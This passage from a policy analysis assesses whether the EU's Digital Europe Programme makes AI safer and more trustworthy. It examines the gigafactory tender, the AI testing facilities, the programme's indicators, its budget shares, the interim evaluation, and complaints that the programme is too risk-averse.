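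By late October no consortium had submitted a bid, and the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This alone does not show that investors have lost interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia and three other firms teamed up in mid-November to bid for a site in the region. The target is to have the new infrastructure working by mid-2028 (Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*), so the gigafactories cannot yet count as evidence that the EU has solved its problem of scale.

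### Does trustworthy AI need frontier-scale money?

Much of the criticism about size assumes that Europe has to build the most powerful AI models itself. Digital Europe's legal objectives on AI, set out earlier, are narrower. A hospital needs suitable data, qualified testers and clear standards to find out whether diagnostic software works on its patients, but it does not need 100,000 chips.

But there is a serious argument that European ownership of AI and cloud infrastructure could help with trust as well as competitiveness. If European hospitals and public authorities rely on foreign providers, Europeans have less control over how those systems work and who can reach the data. According to McNeil, the Commission warned in June 2026 that such dependence could expose data to access from third countries and interrupt services. These risks bear on trust because the EU's requirements for trustworthy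 AI include privacy and technical robustness.

But spending more on computing does not guarantee that control. The gigafactory tender allows large global cloud companies to be major customers, and the services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", according to Open Future. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips will also be American. Open Future adds that building on this scale steers European AI towards systems that need this much computing, before anyone knows whether European users will want them.

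The criticism that Digital Europe was too small is therefore much stronger if the goal is to rival American AI companies than if it is to make the AI Europeans use safe and reliable. Safety and reliability depend more on the amount available for testing than on the size of the whole programme. The European Commission says that the testing facilities cover only a limited number of sectors, that their funding lacks visibility and continuity, and that they need closer links with work on compliance. More money could help with the first two problems, and the amount needed would be small compared with what is spent on competing in AI. The €110.8 million that the Commission had committed to the four facilities by the time of the audit is less than 3% of the estimated cost of one gigafactory.

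## Did the spending make AI more trustworthy?

Testing makes AI safer only if it finds faults and developers then fix them. On this point, critics mainly object that Digital Europe pays organisations to adopt AI and calls the result trustworthy without checking whether the systems are safe, fair or under effective human control.

### Who makes the criticism

The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about Europe's AI industrial policy as a whole, and Open Future makes one about the gigafactories. Both arguments may apply to Digital Europe, but neither is a finding about its AI grants.

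The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* addresses the programme by name, but its complaints are about who can use the programme. The committee wants a higher EU funding rate. It also wants the Commission to make the programme better known among small firms, public authorities, schools and civil society, and to align the programme's goals with those of other EU funds.

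The European Commission reports that citizens, companies and non-governmental organisations consulted for the interim evaluation wanted a more accessible and inclusive programme that builds citizens' trust, and thought that prioritising ethical practices would increase its impact. They were asking for more emphasis on ethics, which stops short of saying that the existing AI projects are untrustworthy. A review of online contributions, also used in the evaluation, found that people considered the programme's efforts on ethical AI, accessibility and energy efficiency sufficient.

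The charge therefore rests mostly on inference from the programme's documents. None of the four legal objectives for AI is to make it safer. The indicators, calls for proposals and budget show whether the Commission has made up for that in practice.

### What the AI indicators count

The table gives the targets for the programme's three AI indicators and the results that the European Commission reported for the end of 2024.

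| Indicator | Target | Result at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money co-invested in testing facilities | €180 million by 2027 | €189.7 million |
| Users of testing facilities, data spaces and algorithm libraries | 1,600 by 2030 | 311 for testing facilities, 77 for the health data space |
| Cases in which organisations decide to use AI | 100 by 2030 | No data |

The first indicator passed its target three years early, but it measures what the facilities cost, not whether they find dangerous faults.

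The second indicator measures demand. Together, the testing facilities and the health data space had 388 users, about a quarter of the 2030 target, which is a reasonable start for services that had only recently opened. But only 53 of the testing facilities' 311 users, or 17%, were small or medium-sized firms. These firms are the least likely to have their own testing laboratories, so the low share matters for safety as well as competitiveness. The total also does not show what each user received, which could range from a document review to months of trials with a robot.

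The third indicator is the most troubling because it can count a safety success as a failure. Suppose a hospital tries out software that sorts emergency patients, learns that it misses strokes in older people, and decides not to buy it. The facility has done its job, but the indicator records nothing. It would have recorded a success if the hospital had ignored the result and installed the software. There is no evidence that any facility has softened its tests to raise the number of adopters, but adoption should not be a testing programme's only measure of results.

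The innovation hubs have better data on results, but these data also describe adoption. Firms can use a questionnaire from the Commission's research centre to assess their own digitalisation before and after working with a hub. The Commission reports that 90% of firms improved and that the largest relative increase, 35%, was in AI adoption and automation. The questionnaire covers "human-centric digitalisation", but a firm can raise its overall score by using more AI, whether or not that AI is reliable.

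Better indicators would not need much new data. Each testing facility must already know how many products it tested, how many it found to have serious faults, and what kinds of faults they were. If it also asked customers six months later whether they had fixed the faults, the Commission would have a direct measure of whether the tests made AI safer. Publishing the totals would not require naming any company.

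### The Commission's evidence

The Commission's main defence is that trustworthiness is a condition of funding and so does not need to be a separate goal. It says AI deployed under the programme must follow principles of "human centricity, transparency and trustworthiness", and the law allows the Commission to cut funding for projects that break the ethical requirements. This approach is sensible if the Commission enforces it. The number of projects it has checked, and how many of those it has corrected or stopped, would show whether it does.

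The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026), which sets out the programme's final round of funding, includes three or four pilot projects with such conditions. Public authorities will use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, for tasks such as answering citizens' questions, planning budgets and supporting decisions on transport. Each pilot will receive €5–7 million from the EU and an equal amount from other sources. The AI models must comply with the AI Act and EU data protection rules, and the authorities must take account of bias, robustness and explainability and keep people in charge of critical decisions.

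These conditions are serious and cover several of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. But the call's stated objective is to "accelerate the adoption" of generative AI, and the three results it lists are the pilots themselves, copies of them in other administrations, and a network of public bodies that use the technology. None of the three is an assessment of how often the systems give wrong answers or whom the errors affect. An authority could therefore copy a chatbot from another country before anyone has published its error rate.

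The call also requires models from European companies or laboratories. Governments have good reasons to care who controls their software, as explained in the previous section. But a European model can output a made-up benefits rule just as an American one can, so it still needs to be tested.

The testing facilities offer more direct evidence. In the Commission's best example, the French laboratory LNE reviewed the documents for Median Technologies' cancer-imaging software and found gaps in them. This was useful preparation for the AI Act, and it probably cost far less than finding the same gaps during certification.

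A review of this kind can show that a company plans to test its software properly, but to measure how the software performs, LNE would have needed scans that the developers had never used, preferably from several hospitals and types of scanner. It could then have counted the cancers the software missed and the healthy patients it flagged, and compared the results by sex or age group. A trial with radiologists would show whether they notice the software's mistakes or simply accept its advice. The European Commission does not report whether the company filled the gaps or changed the software as a result.

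A case from the innovation hubs has a similar weakness. MindChip, an Estonian company that builds crewless robotic boats, needed a system to detect other vessels and buoys. Estonia's hub for AI and robotics helped it develop an AI model that uses images from four cameras. According to the European Commission, the system "reliably detects small boats" at 100 to 150 metres, and the company's turnover has grown by 13–30%.

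Avoiding collisions is a safety benefit, and this is a stronger case than a document review because the hub helped build a working system. But the Commission gives a figure for turnover and none for reliability. The safety of a boat with nobody on board depends heavily on how often the system misses small boats and how much worse it performs in fog or at night.

The programme also supports OpenEuroLLM, a project to build an open-source language model that covers all the EU's official languages. Open models can help with transparency because outside researchers can examine and test them. They could also help people whose languages commercial models handle badly. The European Commission presents the project mainly as a way to increase adoption, but this may be one of the cases where the same spending also makes AI more trustworthy.

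A less discussed risk is that the testing facilities could come to depend on the companies whose products they test. The European Commission expects the next facility to find a long-term business model for when EU and national funding ends. This will probably mean charging those companies, which would give the facility a reason to avoid upsetting them. The Commission warns of a similar problem at the European Digital Media Observatory, a part of the programme that works against disinformation, which could lose its neutrality if large companies supply its co-funding. The same caution should apply to AI testing, where continued public funding for part of the work would reduce the conflict of interest.

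### How much of the money is for safety

The European Commission lists enforcing the AI Act among the aims of its 2025–2027 work programme, but the budget is a better guide to its priorities. The table shows the Commission's figures for the main amounts related to AI.

| Planned spending, 2025–2027 | € million |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC, including AI factories and quantum computers | 820.2 |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | 272.2 |
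| Data spaces and cloud services | 192.8 |
| AI applications and testing | 87.3 |
| – of which generative AI in public administration | 22.8 |
| – of which a new testing facility | 16.0 |

The new testing facility is the clearest investment in safety. It will serve sectors that the four existing facilities do not cover, and the Commission expects the products tested there to comply with the AI Act where the law applies. The facility will also check whether these products protect fundamental rights. It will receive €16 million, which is 0.5% of the €3.2 billion the whole programme has left for the three years. EuroHPC will receive about 51 times as much as the facility.

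That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because computers cost much more than testers and not all of EuroHPC's money is for AI. Some of the other €48.5 million or so for AI applications could also improve safety. That money includes €14.4 million for AI in medical imaging and €9 million for trying out AI-based screening in medical centres, where a well-designed pilot could reveal errors before the technology spreads. But even if all €87.3 million counted as safety spending, it would be less than 3% of the programme's remaining budget.

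Timing is another weakness. The new facility is supposed to help with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under the supervision of a public authority before they sell it. The European Commission's work programme gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for national governments to set up their sandboxes under the AI Act. But applications for the new facility do not close until 2027, and signing the grant and preparing the services will take more time. Companies in sectors without a testing facility may therefore enter a sandbox well before the new one exists.

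No heading in the work programme's contents names AI Act enforcement, technical standards for AI or the evaluation of general-purpose models, though all three matter for trust. Standards turn a general duty such as "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can test, and the AI Office needs to evaluate the most powerful models to check their developers' claims about them. The €22.2 million for support actions, which covers studies and outside technical expertise, could fund contracts for this work, as could earlier work programmes or another EU budget. Without a separate line, Parliament and the public cannot easily see how much Digital Europe contributes to any of the three.

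In the Commission's defence, other parts of the programme also support trust. The work programme sets aside €367.2 million for the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and €67.6 million for online safety and countering disinformation. AI can be used to deceive people online, and the EU's definition of robust AI includes cybersecurity, but protecting a hospital's network from hackers does not show whether its diagnostic software gives the right answer.

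Companies may use AI factories to train models that later reach millions of people, but the programme's ethics clause does not cover these factories. The European Commission describes their work as buying and running supercomputers, supporting developers, making the machines easier to program and teaching skills, and does not list safety testing. EuroHPC has its own work programmes, so any requirement to test a model for safety in return for computing time would have to come from EuroHPC's access rules.

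EuroHPC could require anyone who receives a large amount of free computing time to publish a basic safety evaluation of the finished model. This would be a cheap way to get more safety from the largest part of the AI budget. Small research projects would be exempt, and most start-ups' costs would barely change if the AI factories offered the tests as a service.

### How far the evaluation can settle the question

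The interim evaluation gives a good account of what the programme has built, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the resulting AI is trustworthy, largely because of what the evaluators measured.

In the consultants' survey, which included users of the testing facilities, 54% of users agreed that the services were unique in the EU in scope or quality, 61% that they were more affordable than the alternatives, and 53% that they were more accessible. Grant recipients most often reported a better reputation (58%) and stronger international partnerships (55%), while 38% had launched innovative products or services. The organisations benefited, but a company can improve its reputation and launch a product whether or not the product is safe.

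The evaluation also does not compare the programme's users with similar organisations that did not take part. This matters because many of the firms that worked with a hub would presumably have adopted some AI without it. The European Commission reports that the share of EU companies using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024. It acknowledges that its impact indicators track digitalisation across the EU as a whole and that it cannot establish a clear link between these trends and the programme.

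It hopes to have better evidence for the final evaluation. One plan is to collect the business identification numbers of firms that used the programme's services, match each firm with a similar one that did not, and compare their turnover, profits and productivity. Another is to track whether organisations rely more on European suppliers. Both would improve the evidence on competitiveness and independence, but neither would measure whether the users' AI was any safer.

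A third proposal has more potential. The European Commission has considered adding a code to patents, publications and product specifications when a developer has used a facility that the programme funded. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so the same code could be used to check whether products tested at these facilities cause fewer of them. Incidents may be too rare to give a clear answer at first, but the comparison would test safety directly.

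The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body that checks the quality of Commission evaluations, met the evaluators in January 2025. It advised them not to rely only on the opinions of people who had received money, to compare results as far as possible with what would have happened without the programme, and to avoid strong conclusions that the findings did not support. In June 2025 it gave the draft evaluation a positive opinion with reservations.

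The Board wanted a clearer account of how the programme contributes to the EU's autonomy, security and competitiveness, and of whether the indicators can measure this. It also asked for more on private finance, overlap with the post-pandemic recovery fund and recent changes in technology. The Commission revised the text, adding targets and starting values for the indicators. This makes the evaluation more credible on the subjects it covers. But the Commission lists no reservation from the Board about trustworthy AI, so the Board's opinion offers little reassurance on that point.

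The consultants' recommendations to the European Commission follow the same priorities: more organisations using the infrastructure, simpler reporting, closer links with other programmes and easier access across borders. More use of a testing facility could improve safety, but only if someone records what the tests find.

### Is the programme too cautious?

Some of the organisations that received funding made the opposite complaint, telling the evaluators that the programme is "too risk-averse" and that its emphasis on preventing privacy and cybersecurity risks can overshadow gains in productivity and better services. Excessive caution can harm people, for example if a privacy review delays a tool that detects cancer earlier.

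This complaint is useful evidence that the programme's conditions are applied in practice, because organisations would not complain about rules that nobody applied. However, the European Commission does not say how many organisations complained, and they were commenting on the whole programme. Beneficiaries also have an interest in lighter rules, as campaigners do in finding fault.

The two complaints are compatible, because a project can spend months on privacy and security paperwork before it starts and never have to report how often its AI makes mistakes. In that case, asking for less paperwork at the start and more evidence of performance at the end would address both complaints. Users of the programme's services have asked for easier access to testing environments, which suggests that at least some would welcome the change.
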